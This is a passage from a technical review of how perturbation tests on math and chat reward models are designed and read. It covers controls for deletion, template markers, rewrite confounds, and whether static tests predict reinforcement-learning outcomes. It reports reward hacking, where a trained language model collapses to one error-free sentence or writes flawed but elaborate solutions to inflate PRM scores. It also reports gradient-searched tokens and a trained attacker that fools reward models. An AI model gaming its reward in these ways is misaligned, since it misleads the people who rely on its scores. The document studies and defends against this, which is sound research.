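The score rises if the inserted steps score above the solution's average. Two steps added to a three-step solution have a combined weight of 2/5, compared with 1/7 when added to a twelve-step one, so padding affects short solutions more.

The proof assumes that the original steps keep their scores. This holds if the inserted steps all come at the end, but in the paper's own example they follow the first and second steps, and every later step then has a changed context. If rᵢ′ is the new score of original step i, the exact change is

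$$\Delta S = \frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar{r}_{\text{ins}} - \bar{r}\right) + \frac{1}{k+m}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(r_i' - r_i\right)$$

The first term is an effect of averaging. The second shows whether padding changed the PRM's scores for the real steps, which is the more interesting question, and a researcher can compute it directly from the step scores. Shihab and colleagues report only the combined effect:

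| Model | Solutions gaining over 10% in score | Fall in correlation with correctness | Share of correlation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 47.6% | 0.089 | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 38.8% | 0.093 | 24% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 0.128 | 34% |
| Skywork | 11.8% | 0.048 | 12% |
| RLHFlow | 1.9% | −0.059 | None |

The Qwen PRM has the highest inflation rate, but a correct scorer of steps could have one just as high. Suppose that a five-step solution goes wrong at step 3 and the scorer gives it 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 0.40. Sound restatements after steps 1 and 2 add two more scores of 1, which raises the average to 4/7, or 0.57, a gain of 43%. A right solution already scores 1 at every step, so its average doesn't rise. About half of the solutions in this test have an error inserted near the middle, so a correct scorer could show an inflation rate of nearly 50%, close to Qwen's 47.6%. Shihab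 and colleagues don't give separate rates for right and wrong solutions, which would show whether this explains Qwen's rate.

Using the minimum step score, as Tiwari and colleagues do for this PRM, would remove the averaging effect, because an extra step can't raise the minimum unless it also raises the scores of later original steps. They also tested making the wording of steps longer without adding new steps. The mean score fell by 0.01 for the Qwen PRM and 0.03 for Skywork, so extra words alone did not inflate either model's scores.

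## Telling reliance on a feature from damage done by the edit

When Xu and colleagues deleted the problem, the Llama outcome reward model lost 29% of its best-of-8 gain. The model may have relied on the problem to detect wrong solutions, or it may have scored solutions less accurately because it was never trained on solutions without a problem. Every edit in the previous sections raises the same doubt, because each takes something out of the input and also makes the text differ from the training data in other ways.

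### Input unlike the training data

Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in a 2019 study of image classifiers. Researchers used to test an explanation of a classifier by blanking out the pixels it rated as important and measuring how far accuracy fell. But blanked-out images don't look like the training photographs, so accuracy might fall no matter which pixels were blanked out. Hooker and colleagues therefore trained a new classifier on the blanked-out images before measuring its accuracy, which they called "remove and retrain".

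An empty problem field causes the same difficulty for a reward model. A cheap check is to take the problem away in several ways:

| In place of Jeff's problem | What it keeps normal | What may still confuse the model |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | Nothing | The field is never empty in training |
| Neutral placeholder, "[problem omitted]" | The field contains text | The text announces that something is missing |
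| Generic instruction, "Please respond." | The field contains an ordinary request | The request is short and has no mathematics in it |
| Filler of the same length, with no question in it | The length, and the position of every later word | The model may treat the filler as an unrelated problem |

All four inputs remove the same information, so a correct scorer would give a solution almost the same score with each. Any large difference in score comes from the form of the edit. If the score drops by 0.30 with the empty field and by 0.05 to 0.08 with the other three, most of the 0.30 is damage done by the edit. Similar scores with all four are weaker evidence that the edits did no damage, because all four lack a question and could distort the score in the same way.

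Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used three fixed prompts ("Please respond.", "Write something." and an empty prompt). They also tested whether a mismatch in length explained the drop in score when they replaced the original prompt with a random one. Choosing replacements of similar length to the original changed the drop by at most 0.03 standard deviations in each of the six main models, so the mismatch explains almost none of the drop.

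A more direct control uses an error that remains visible after the edit. "6 × 5 = 35" is wrong with or without Jeff's problem, so a working reward model should still score this solution below the one with "6 × 5 = 30". Suppose a model ranks such pairs correctly 95% of the time with the problem and 94% without it. It evidently still detects arithmetic errors without the problem, so if it now accepts solutions that it used to reject for misreading the problem, the missing information is the likely reason. If accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, deleting the problem has disrupted the scoring itself, and the test can't show how much the model relied on the problem. The corresponding control for truncated solutions is an error in the part that remains.

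### Retraining on the edited input

Training a second reward model on solutions without problems makes the edited input familiar to it. Like the hypothesis-only classifiers, this model shows how well the candidates can be judged without the problem, but not whether the first model uses the problem.

The deletion result is still useful alongside the result of retraining without problems. On GSM8K with eight candidates, the Llama outcome model's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 68.6% after deletion. If a second model of the same kind, trained without problems, were to reach 72.7%, then 2.0 of the 6.1 points lost would reflect information that only the problem supplies. The other 4.1 would be the gap between the original model and one that had adapted to the missing problem.

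The 4.1 points may not all be damage. The retrained model might learn clues that the original never used, such as phrases common in wrong solutions. Those would raise its accuracy and widen the gap even if the empty field had done no harm to the original model. The retrained model's accuracy also depends on its training settings, so a badly trained one would make the problem look more necessary than it is.

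A developer could instead leave the problem out of a tenth of the training examples. Training would then cover inputs with and without the problem, so deleting the problem would be a fair test of the resulting model. But the result would apply to this new model, not to the ones people already use.

### Missing template markers

Before a reward model reads a problem and solution, a program usually wraps them in a chat template, which adds special markers where each message starts and ends. An edit that removes one of these by accident can change a score far more than the intended edit does. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured this by removing the markers deliberately and repeating their random-prompt test. The table gives the drop in score under a wrong prompt, in standard deviations:

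| Reward model | Full template | No start marker | No end marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.51 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 3.54 | 2.22 |
| Tulu-3 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.52 |
| ArmoRM | 3.64 | 3.77 | 0.68 |
| URM | 3.25 | 3.21 | 0.28 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.37 |

Removing the start marker hardly matters, but removing the end marker accounts for most of the drop for three of the models. This is probably because these models compute the score at the last token of the input, which was always the end marker in training. Without it, the model has to produce a score at an ordinary word or full stop. The model in the last row is the exception because its format has no end marker.

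In this case, the damage hides the model's reliance on the prompt. If a researcher's code dropped the end marker, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B's scores would fall by only half a standard deviation under a wrong prompt, and the researcher might conclude that the model relies little on prompts. Truncation tests are especially prone to this mistake because cutting the end off a formatted input also removes the end marker. PRMs that output a score at a marker after each step have the same weakness, because an edit that merges two lines can delete a marker.

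Two checks catch most such faults. The researcher can print the tokens of an edited and an unedited input side by side and confirm that they differ only where they should. She can also run a null edit, in which the code takes the input apart and reassembles it unchanged. The scores should match the originals except for numerical noise. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored three models on different hardware at higher numerical precision, the new scores correlated with the old at 0.9996 or above. This implies noise of roughly 0.03 standard deviations, so a change of that size after an edit is not evidence that the edit had an effect.

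### Rewrites that change more than one thing

A program can change "3 miles" to "4 miles" without altering any other character. Edits to style or tone usually need a language model, which tends to change other features besides the one it was asked to change. It may correct a spelling mistake, shorten a sentence or, in mathematics, repair a wrong step.

Reber and colleagues proposed a correction in 2024, in a method called RATE. The language model rewrites a response to remove the feature and then rewrites the result to put the feature back. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether confident wording, such as "clearly", raises the score of Jeff's solution. (The scores are invented.)

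| Version | Confident wording | Rewrites | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, y | Yes | 0 | 0.80 |
| Wording removed, y⁻ | No | 1 | 0.70 |
| Wording restored, y⁻⁺ | Yes | 2 | 0.72 |

The simple estimate compares the original with the first rewrite, while RATE compares the two rewrites:

$$\text{simple} = r(x, y) - r(x, y^{-}) = 0.10, \qquad \text{RATE} = r(x, y^{-+}) - r(x, y^{-}) = 0.02$$

Both rewritten versions have been through the language model, so its habitual changes affect both scores and cancel. In this example they account for 0.08 of the 0.10. The correction assumes that the second rewrite adds no new side effects. It also can't remove a side effect that changes along with the feature. If the feature is "explains each step", removing it shortens the solution and restoring it lengthens the solution, so any effect of length stays in the estimate.

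He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use a different check. They train a language model to propose features that might explain why a reward model scored one response above another. To test a proposed feature, they add it to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one, and they count a full success only if the first score rises and the second falls. For a reward model called FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, they report these success rates:

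| Source of the proposed features | Adding worked | Removing worked | Both worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Explanations, an earlier method with a fixed list of attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| RewardExplainer, built on Qwen3-4B | 65% | 59% | 48% |

The test requires the score to rise when the rewriter adds a feature and fall when it removes one. This guards against a rewriter that improves every response it edits, because its removals would also raise the score and fail the test. Even among the features from RewardExplainer, about a quarter of those that passed when added failed when removed.

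The design leaves another artefact in place because it always adds to the low-scoring response and removes from the high-scoring one. Rewrites by the same language model tend to resemble each other, so rewriting alone could raise a low score and lower a high one. The low success rates of Contrastive Explanations suggest that this effect is not strong. A researcher could measure it by asking for a rewrite that changes nothing in particular, or by rewriting the edited response back, as RATE does.

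Researchers can also check directly whether an edit changed only what it was meant to, though they may lose some inputs by doing so. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had a second language model judge whether their 1,407 paraphrased prompts preserved the task, and it rated 90% as doing so. Dropping the other 10% changed the mean shift in score by at most 0.016 standard deviations, so impure paraphrases hardly affected that result. But 50 of the 519 original prompts never received a valid paraphrase. Those had a median length of 113 words, against 40 for the rest, and half of them came from longer conversations. The finding that rewording barely moves scores is therefore based mostly on short prompts.

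### Checks that look at the score first

Tiwari and colleagues first had GPT-4o judge whether each edit in PRM-BiasBench had worked as intended. People then reviewed only the pairs in which the score had moved by more than 0.5, and removed any with confounding faults. This saves labour, but it makes the quality of the data depend on the scores that the data should test.

Suppose GPT-4o is asked to reword 1,000 correct solutions without changing their meaning, but it breaks 50 of them and doesn't detect the errors. Reviewers then check only the solutions whose PRM scores drop sharply. If a PRM detects 40 of the new errors, it lowers those scores and the reviewers remove all 40 solutions. If a PRM detects none, its scores stay high and nobody reviews the broken solutions. After the review, both PRMs appear equally stable, although only the first detected any errors.

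Edits meant to alter meaning have the opposite problem. An inserted assumption may happen to be true, in which case the PRM's score should not change. If the score stays the same, no reviewer checks the pair, and the test wrongly counts it as an error that the PRM missed.

Both biases favour the main conclusion that Tiwari and colleagues draw from these tests, which is that PRMs ignore changes of style but often miss faults of logic. They call this a "fluency-logic dissociation". The conclusion may still be right. The size of the biases depends on how many faulty edits GPT-4o missed, and they report neither that number nor how many pairs the reviewers removed.

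Shihab and colleagues avoided the problem for the edits they checked. Their annotators didn't know the PRM scores or the type of edit, and they agreed well with each other (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The annotators rejected 1.1% of solutions with added confidence markers such as "clearly", compared with 11.3% of reordered ones. That difference is some evidence for keeping edits small and mechanical.

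A researcher can still concentrate on large score changes if she also samples the small ones. Suppose 60 of 1,000 edits moved the score by more than 0.5, and she reviews all 60 and finds 30 invalid. She then reviews a random 200 of the other 940 and finds 10 invalid, which implies about 47 among the 940. The estimated invalid share is (30 + 47) / 1,000, or 7.7%. If she had reviewed only the 60, she would have found fewer than half of the invalid edits. To estimate the mean change without the invalid edits, she can drop those she found and weight each valid edit in the sample of 200 by 940/200.

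### Edits of unequal size

Deleting the problem and removing half of the solution take away different amounts of text and information, so their effects can't be compared directly.

Counting the deleted words doesn't show how strong an edit is either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored the last reply in 163 conversations after each of two deletions. One deleted everything before the user's last message. The other deleted only the assistant's earlier replies, so it removed less text.

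| Reward model | Only the last user message kept | Earlier assistant replies dropped |
|---|---|---|
| URM | 1.08 | 0.42 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Tulu-3 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 1.40 |

(The values are mean absolute changes in score, in standard deviations.)

For DPA-Mistral-7B, the smaller deletion changed the score twice as much as the larger one. The smaller deletion left several user messages in a row with no replies between them, and the model may have reacted more to this odd format than to the lost content. The larger deletion left only the last message, which at least looks like an ordinary short conversation.

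The best comparison for a deletion is a sham edit, which disturbs the text equally but removes nothing the solution needs. In Jeff's solution, a researcher could add a restatement after the first step, such as "So each return trip comes to 6 miles." She then makes two versions of the longer solution, one without the restatement and one without "Five round trips are 6 × 5 = 30 miles." The deleted lines are about equally long, but only the second is a needed step. If both deletions lower the score by 0.10, the model is reacting to shorter text. If deleting the restatement lowers the score by 0.01 and deleting the real step lowers it by 0.10, about 0.09 of the second drop comes from the missing step.

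When an edit has no natural sham, the researcher can vary its size. Removing one step, then two, then three shows whether the score falls steadily or drops sharply at the first cut. A sharp drop followed by little further change suggests that the model is reacting to the presence of any edit. It could also mean that the first cut removed the one essential step, so the researcher should vary the order of the cuts across solutions.

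### Testing the test where the true dependence is known

Even without artefacts, two sound procedures can give different answers about the same input. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations* (Xie, 2026) shows this with simulated players whose decision rule Xie wrote. In each of 200 rounds, a player chooses one of four options whose payoffs drift slowly. In one version, the player learns the value of each option from past rewards and picks the best one, except that 10% of its choices are random. Its choices therefore depend only on rewards.

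Xie trained neural networks to predict the next choice from the earlier choices and rewards. He then tested their dependence on rewards in two ways. In one, he trained a new network that never received the rewards. In the other, he kept the trained network and replaced each player's rewards with those of another player. The table converts his loss figures into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each predictor gave to the choice that the player actually made:

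| Predictor | Correct rewards | Another player's rewards | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's true rule | 70% | 9% | 2.067 |
| GRU, a small recurrent network | 66% | 42% | 0.458 |
| LLaMA, a language model with 70 billion parameters | 68% | 56% | 0.194 |
| Transformer, trained from scratch | 63% | 58% | 0.084 |

LLaMA predicts almost as well as the true rule, but its loss rises less than a tenth as much as the rule's when the rewards are wrong. When Xie retrained LLaMA without rewards, the typical probability was 62% and the loss rose by only 0.083, less than half the rise from replacing the rewards. Past choices explain both results. A player who keeps choosing the same option has probably been earning well from it, so a network can predict the next choice from earlier ones and give little weight to the rewards. A solution that restates its problem creates the same kind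 of redundancy for a reward model.

Xie's warning is for researchers who would treat the network as a stand-in for the player and conclude that the player cares little about rewards. A test of a reward model studies the network itself, so a small response to replacement is a fact about the model being tested. The difference between retraining and replacement still applies to reward models. Retraining measures how much worse the model predicts after it has adapted to losing the information, while replacement measures how a fixed model responds to misleading information. Neither is the single correct measure of dependence on the input, and Xie advises against expressing a model's effect as a percentage of the true effect.

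A more accurate model does not necessarily respond more like the true rule. In this game, a simple learning rule with two fitted parameters predicted less accurately than LLaMA, but its responses to the replaced rewards were closer to the player's. In a second game, on a grid of 25 positions, LLaMA did better on both measures.

Xie compares responses one prediction at a time, so that opposite errors can't cancel. The same idea works for reward models whenever a program can calculate the correct scores, as it can for Jeff's problem. If r and r′ are the model's scores before and after the edit, and r* and r*′ are the correct ones, the response error over n solutions is

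$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,(r_i' - r_i) - (r_i^{*\prime} - r_i^{*})\,\right|$$

Suppose a researcher changes the 3 miles in Jeff's problem to 4. The solution ending in 30 becomes wrong and the one ending in 40 becomes right, so their scores should change by −1 and +1. A model that ignores the problem changes neither score. Its mean change is 0, the same as the correct scorer's. But its response error is 1, the worst possible for a model that never moves a score in the wrong direction.

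A researcher can also run the test on reward models built to have a known dependence on a feature. For example, they can train a model on solutions paired with random problems, while each label still records whether the solution was right for its original problem. The problem field then carries no information about the label, so the model should not learn to use it. If deleting the field still lowers this model's scores, the drop is damage done by the edit, and its size roughly indicates how much damage to expect in a similar model trained normally. This requires a training run, but a small model would be enough to check the procedure.

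### A protocol for testing use of the problem

The steps below test whether a reward model uses the problem. The same order applies to an edit to the solution, with a sham edit in place of the reworded problem.

1. Decide what the score means (a right answer, future success or sound steps) and how to combine step scores. Write down how a correct scorer would respond to each edit before scoring anything.
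2. For each problem, collect three solutions: a correct one, one with only an arithmetic error, and one that only misreads the problem. A few hundred problems are enough to detect moderate effects.
3. Make the edits with a program where possible. If a language model has to write them, have it rewrite back as well.
4. Have people check a random sample of every kind of edit without seeing any scores. Correct or drop faulty types of edit at this stage.
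5. Compare the tokens of edited and unedited inputs, and confirm that every template marker is still there.
6. Score each of the three solutions under this minimum set of conditions:
   - the original problem
   - a null edit
   - a harmless rewording of the problem
   - an empty problem field
   - a generic instruction
   - the original problem with one number changed, so that the right answer changes
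7. Compare solutions to the same problem, and report the changes separately for each type of solution, with intervals that treat the problem as the unit.
8. If the result still depends on whether the solutions give their problems away, train a second model without problems.

With 500 problems, the sixth step requires 500 × 3 × 6 = 9,000 scores. Scoring 32 candidates per problem would require 16,000 for a single condition.

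The next table shows what a researcher can conclude from each pattern of results. She should work through it from the top, because a failure in the first three rows makes the later ones unreliable.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The null edit moves scores by more than numerical noise | None, until she finds the fault in the formatting |
| The empty field lowers scores much more than the generic instruction does | The empty field causes most of the drop, and only the smaller drop could reflect use of the problem |
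| Without the problem, the solution with an arithmetic error scores as high as the correct one | The model doesn't work properly on this input, so the deletion test is uninformative |
| Rewording the problem moves scores as much as changing a number | The model reacts to altered text, with no sign that it compares the numbers |
| Deletion and the changed number both have little effect, and the misreading scores as high as the correct solution | The score hardly depends on the problem |
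| Deletion has little effect and the changed number a large one, but the misreading still scores high | The model compares surface features such as digits, but doesn't check that the solution answers the problem |
| The misreading scores low with the problem and rises without it, while the correct solution stays high | The model uses the problem much as a correct scorer would |
| Deletion lowers all three solutions equally | The overall level has shifted, which leaves best-of-N unchanged but could affect filtering across problems |
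| A second model trained without problems selects almost as well | These candidates rarely require the problem, whether or not the original model uses it |

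## What the tests predict about selection and training

In a perturbation test, the reward model scores solutions that a language model has already written. Best-of-N selection gives it roughly the same kind of inputs. But during reinforcement learning, the language model's solutions move away from those in the test, so a reward model that passes may still fail in training.

### Two training runs

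Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school math competition. They used GRPO, which samples several solutions to each problem and makes those with above-average scores more likely. The only reward was a PRM's score, which was the last score from the 1.5B Skywork PRM in one run and the minimum score from the 7B Qwen PRM in the other.

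With Skywork, the mean score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. With Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0.

If a PRM estimated the chance of success correctly, its average score would match the accuracy, so the Skywork result is a serious failure of the PRM. The low accuracy alone is weaker evidence against the PRM, because the language model could solve hardly any of the problems before training. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so 4% is about one problem. If every sampled solution is wrong, even a correct scorer gives them all 0, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Training on easier problems would show whether the PRM also misleads a language model that could have improved.

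The collapse mentioned earlier happened in the Qwen run, where the language model wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error, so a PRM that looks for the first error should score it near 1, and under minimum aggregation further steps could not have raised the score. The exploit worked because an unfinished solution was rewarded for having no errors. Changing the aggregation rule would not have fixed this, because a one-step solution has the same minimum, mean and last score. Giving 0 to any solution without a final answer would have blocked the exploit, and a truncation test that kept only the opening sentence could have predicted it without any training.

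### Rewording the trained model's solutions

In the Skywork run, the language model learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of its score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had it solve 2025 AIME problems, which it had not trained on. They reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics and scored them again.

| Solutions to the 2025 problems | Mean score |
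|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, so the paper attributes 43% of the gain to style and the rest to content.

They did not reword the untrained model's solutions as a control, and the 43% depends on how those would have scored. If b is the untrained model's mean score after rewording, the share of the gain that rewording removes is

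$$1 - \frac{0.472 - b}{0.395}$$

This gives a share of 43% only if b, the untrained model's score, is still 0.246 after rewording. The share is 30% if rewording lowers that score to 0.196, and 55% if rewording raises it to 0.296, which could happen if the rewriter tidies up a small model's clumsy prose.

Most of the 0.226 gain that remains after rewording is probably undeserved too, because accuracy on the training problems stayed at or below 4%. It could come from features that rewording keeps, such as the number of steps or mathematics that only looks relevant.

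This drop of 0.169 is about eight times the 0.02 drop in the 7B Skywork PRM's mean score from rewording ordinary solutions, so the static test apparently missed a weakness that appeared in training. The comparison is imperfect because the training run used the 1.5B Skywork PRM, which may be more sensitive to wording in general.

Both results could be true of a single PRM. Suppose a phrase adds 0.2 to a solution's score but appears in only 2% of ordinary solutions. Removing it lowers the mean score by 0.004, too little to notice. If training makes the phrase appear in 85% of solutions, removing it lowers the mean by 0.17.

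Rare phrases can also affect best-of-N, and more so as N grows. A phrase that appears in 2% of solutions has a 28% chance of appearing in at least one of 16 candidates, and a 73% chance with 64. A researcher should therefore look at the largest score changes as well as the mean, and repeat the static test on solutions from a partly trained language model.

### Searching for weaknesses

A direct search can find some weaknesses without a full training run. Tiwari and colleagues used each PRM's gradients to search for 100 tokens that would maximize its scores for eight flawed solutions. They then inserted the same tokens into eight solutions to other problems.

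| Test | Skywork PRM | Qwen PRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording ordinary solutions, mean change in score | −0.02 (7B) | −0.01 |
| Adding the 100 tokens, mean score on other problems | 0.305 → 0.924 (1.5B) | 0.287 → 0.245 |
| Reinforcement learning, final score and accuracy | Above 0.8, at most 4% (1.5B) | 1.0, 0% |

The search gave a clear warning about the 1.5B Skywork PRM but none about the Qwen PRM, because the language model learned to shorten its solutions and the search could only add tokens. The search also found much less to exploit in the 7B Skywork PRM, whose mean score rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, so the 1.5B result may not apply to the larger model.

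*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) compared small edits with a trained attacker on chat reward models. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target reward model scores high and another reward model scores low. An attack succeeds if the target prefers a response that human judges consider worse than the alternative. Against three large reward models, the trained attacker succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases, while TextFooler, an older method that replaces words with synonyms, succeeded in 13% to 20%. One target, with 340 billion parameters, gave high scores to responses without punctuation, a weakness that few researchers would have thought to test for.

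### Forecasting the effect of a new reward model

Developers who find a weakness often retrain or replace the reward model, and they usually learn whether that helped only after another training run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tried to predict the result in advance. (The "edits" in their title are changes to the reward model, not to its input.)

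One of their two forecasts relies on a perturbation test. They delete a feature k, such as headers, from a response, keep every other character, and call the mean drop in score the feature's counterfactual price:

$$p_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, y) - r(x, y^{-k})\,\big]$$

If the new reward model gives more reward for headers than the old one does, the language model should learn to write more headers and more of whatever usually accompanies them.

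The other forecast needs no deletions. Let Δr be the new reward model's score for a response minus the old one's, and let fₖ be the amount of feature k in the response. For each prompt, they compute the covariance between fₖ and Δr over the sampled responses, then average over prompts:

$$\text{change in the mean of } f_k \;\approx\; \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}_x(f_k, \Delta r)\big]$$

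The constant κ reflects how far training moves the language model. The formula follows from the fact that each reinforcement learning update favours responses that score above the average for their prompt. A feature therefore becomes more common if the responses that contain it score well, whatever the reason.

The two forecasts can differ even for four responses to one prompt. (The numbers are invented.)

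| Response | Words | Headers | Δr | Part of Δr due to the price of headers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | No | 0 | 0 |
| B | 200 | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 300 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D | 400 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Covariance with words | | | 12.5 | 5 |

In both forecasts, responses get longer because headers appear in the longer ones. But the new reward model also rewards length directly, which deleting headers doesn't measure. The forecast based on deleting headers therefore shows less than half the increase of the other.

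To test the forecasts, Wang and colleagues trained eight copies of a reward model to give more or less reward for four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. A ninth copy, the placebo, kept the original rewards for these features. They fixed every forecast beforehand, then trained six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on each copy for 200 steps, making 54 runs in all. They excluded two of the eight altered copies, under a rule set in advance, because these made many responses run to the length limit.

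| Share of the response explained | Counterfactual prices | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Headers, list markers and length together | 50% | 82% |
| Length alone | 7% | 84% |
| Three real replacements for the reward model | 30% | 77% |

Both forecasts correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes whose predicted sign was the same in all six versions. They differed on the size of the changes, mainly because of length. The last row uses constants fitted to the new runs. In the stricter test, which uses constants from the earlier runs, the covariance forecast still explained 66%.

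Any test that makes one edit at a time can also underestimate the effect of making several edits together. Deleting headers and bold text lowered the original reward model's score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, or 2.4 times the sum of the separate drops. The two kinds of formatting partly substitute for each other, so the score falls little while either one remains.

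The effect of deleting a feature and the feature's covariance with the score also have different uses. A deletion isolates the feature's effect on the reward model's score, which a researcher needs to explain that score. Covariance is more relevant to training, where a language model moves towards whole responses that score well, rather than adding headers and leaving everything else unchanged.

Wang and colleagues also forecast the gap between the reward model's score and a "gold" score, the average from two stronger reward models. A growing gap suggests that the language model is exploiting the reward model. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six remaining copies by their effect on this gap almost perfectly (Spearman correlation 0.94), but by steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77. With only six copies, a correlation that far from zero would arise by chance about one time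 in ten, but the ranking also reversed in a replication (−0.60) and under GRPO (−0.83). The three real replacements kept their order. A forecast of which features will spread can therefore stay accurate for longer than a forecast of whether quality will suffer.

These results come from one small language model and essentially one family of reward models, and from features that a program can find and delete cleanly. Nobody has yet tested the method on mathematics, but the same formula helps to explain the AIME results if the feature is correctness and the whole score replaces Δr. If a language model solves a problem with probability a, and its right solutions score g higher on average than its wrong ones, the covariance is a(1 − a)g. With g at 0.5, this is 0.125 when a is 0.5 but only 0.015 when a is 0.03, so even a good PRM would have raised accuracy slowly at first. A researcher could also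 compute the covariance between the score and the number of steps before training. For the Qwen PRM, a strongly negative value would have been a sign that training was about to make solutions shorter.

### Training on edited examples

An obvious remedy for a reward model that fails a perturbation test is to train it on the edit. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this with a chat version of problem replacement. They started with 700,000 pairs of responses and added pairs that contain responses to other prompts. They labeled a response to the right prompt as better than a response to another prompt, and two responses to other prompts as a tie. They kept only the added pairs that an ordinary reward model had judged poorly, for a total of 2.4 million pairs.

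On RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs in which one response is known to be better, RRM raised average accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. The effect on selection was larger. When the reward model chose among 64 responses, the length-adjusted win rate of the chosen responses against GPT-4's rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, and the chosen responses were about 40% shorter. When each reward model picked the pairs for training language models with DPO, a method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses, the adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Some of these gains may come from RRM's larger training set, which had 3.4 times as many pairs, since the paper does not compare RRM with a model trained on equally many ordinary pairs.

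RRM's labels are less suitable for mathematics. With Jeff's problem as the prompt, RRM would teach a reward model to prefer the wrong solution ending in 15 over a correct solution to the rope problem. Neither solves Jeff's problem, so a correct scorer would give both 0. The method therefore rewards on-topic solutions, which a model can recognize without checking whether they are right. This might explain why accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. But when Lu and colleagues adapted RRM to a different kind of reward model and a smaller dataset, accuracy rose by 8.5 points on reasoning and fell by 8.8 on safety. In the original study, reasoning had fallen and safety had risen, so the effect on each category seems to depend on the implementation.

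Lu and colleagues' own method uses the decoder that predicts a prompt's embedding from a response. Let s be the squared error of that prediction, which should be small when a response fits its prompt. For a pair with preferred response a and rejected response b, they change the usual training loss to

$$L = -\log \sigma\big( (r_a - r_b) + k\,(s_a - s_b) \big)$$

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula and k sets the strength of the correction. If the preferred response fits the prompt better, the added term is negative, and the reward model must widen its margin further to reach the same loss. If it fits worse, the reward model learns less from the pair. This causes trouble when the right response is a refusal, because a refusal can look off topic. They therefore switch the term off for the most extreme 7% of pairs, yet safety accuracy still fell by 1.5 points in their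 9B model and 4.2 points in their 2B model.

In DynaCF, Liu and colleagues (a different team from RRM's) combine the margin changes and preference flips that style edits cause into a sensitivity s. They update s at every step and weight each training pair by max(0.1, 1 − s). This requires about 12% more computation. Adding the edited pairs as extra training examples lowered the average over three benchmarks from 74.9 to between 73.8 and 74.4.

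DynaCF's results also depend on when sensitivity is measured. Measuring it only once, before training, gave 66.4% accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark that sets style against substance, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training. Updating the measurement throughout training gave 73.1%. Sensitivity to an edit evidently changes as the reward model learns, so an early test may be a poor guide to the finished model.

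| Method | RewardBench accuracy | Main cost | Check on edits outside its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM, 9B | 80.6 → 84.2 | 3.4 times as many pairs, lower reasoning accuracy | Phrases and symbols planted in the data |
| Prompt decoder, 9B | 83.1 → 85.4 | Lower safety accuracy | Lengthened and off-topic rewrites |
| DynaCF, 4B | 83.2 → 85.5 | About 12% more computation | New pairs, but similar kinds of style |

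(The base models and training data differ, so the rows don't show which method is best.)

A model that passes a test using the edit it was trained on may have learned only that edit, so tests using other edits are more informative. RRM's developers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses before training. When they later added the phrase to some of the candidates in best-of-N, RRM selected those candidates less often than an ordinary reward model did. A similar test with bold text and an emoji gave the same result. RRM had never trained on edits that added or removed the phrase, but its extra training pairs spread the phrase across winning and losing responses, so the phrase test still measured the problem RRM was built to fix.

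Lu and colleagues made longer and shorter versions of the same responses. An ordinary reward model favoured one version about 75% of the time, while their reward model chose the two almost equally often. Their model also preferred the on-topic version to an off-topic one in 64% of cases, up from 50%. It had not trained on these rewrites, but they had used the same underlying responses, including lengthened versions, to choose which version of the decoder to keep, so the check was not fully independent. Using their model for best-of-8 selection raised the length-adjusted win rate only slightly, from 48.3% to 49.9%.

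Neither Lu and colleagues nor DynaCF's developers trained a language model on their reward model's scores. Bukharin and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with RRM and found it a strong baseline, but their own method was more stable. They added about 1,000 of their trained attacker's responses to the reward model's training data as losing examples, then trained a new attacker against the improved model. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked. The language model trained with the resulting reward model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the language model worse, perhaps because the attacks were too alike.
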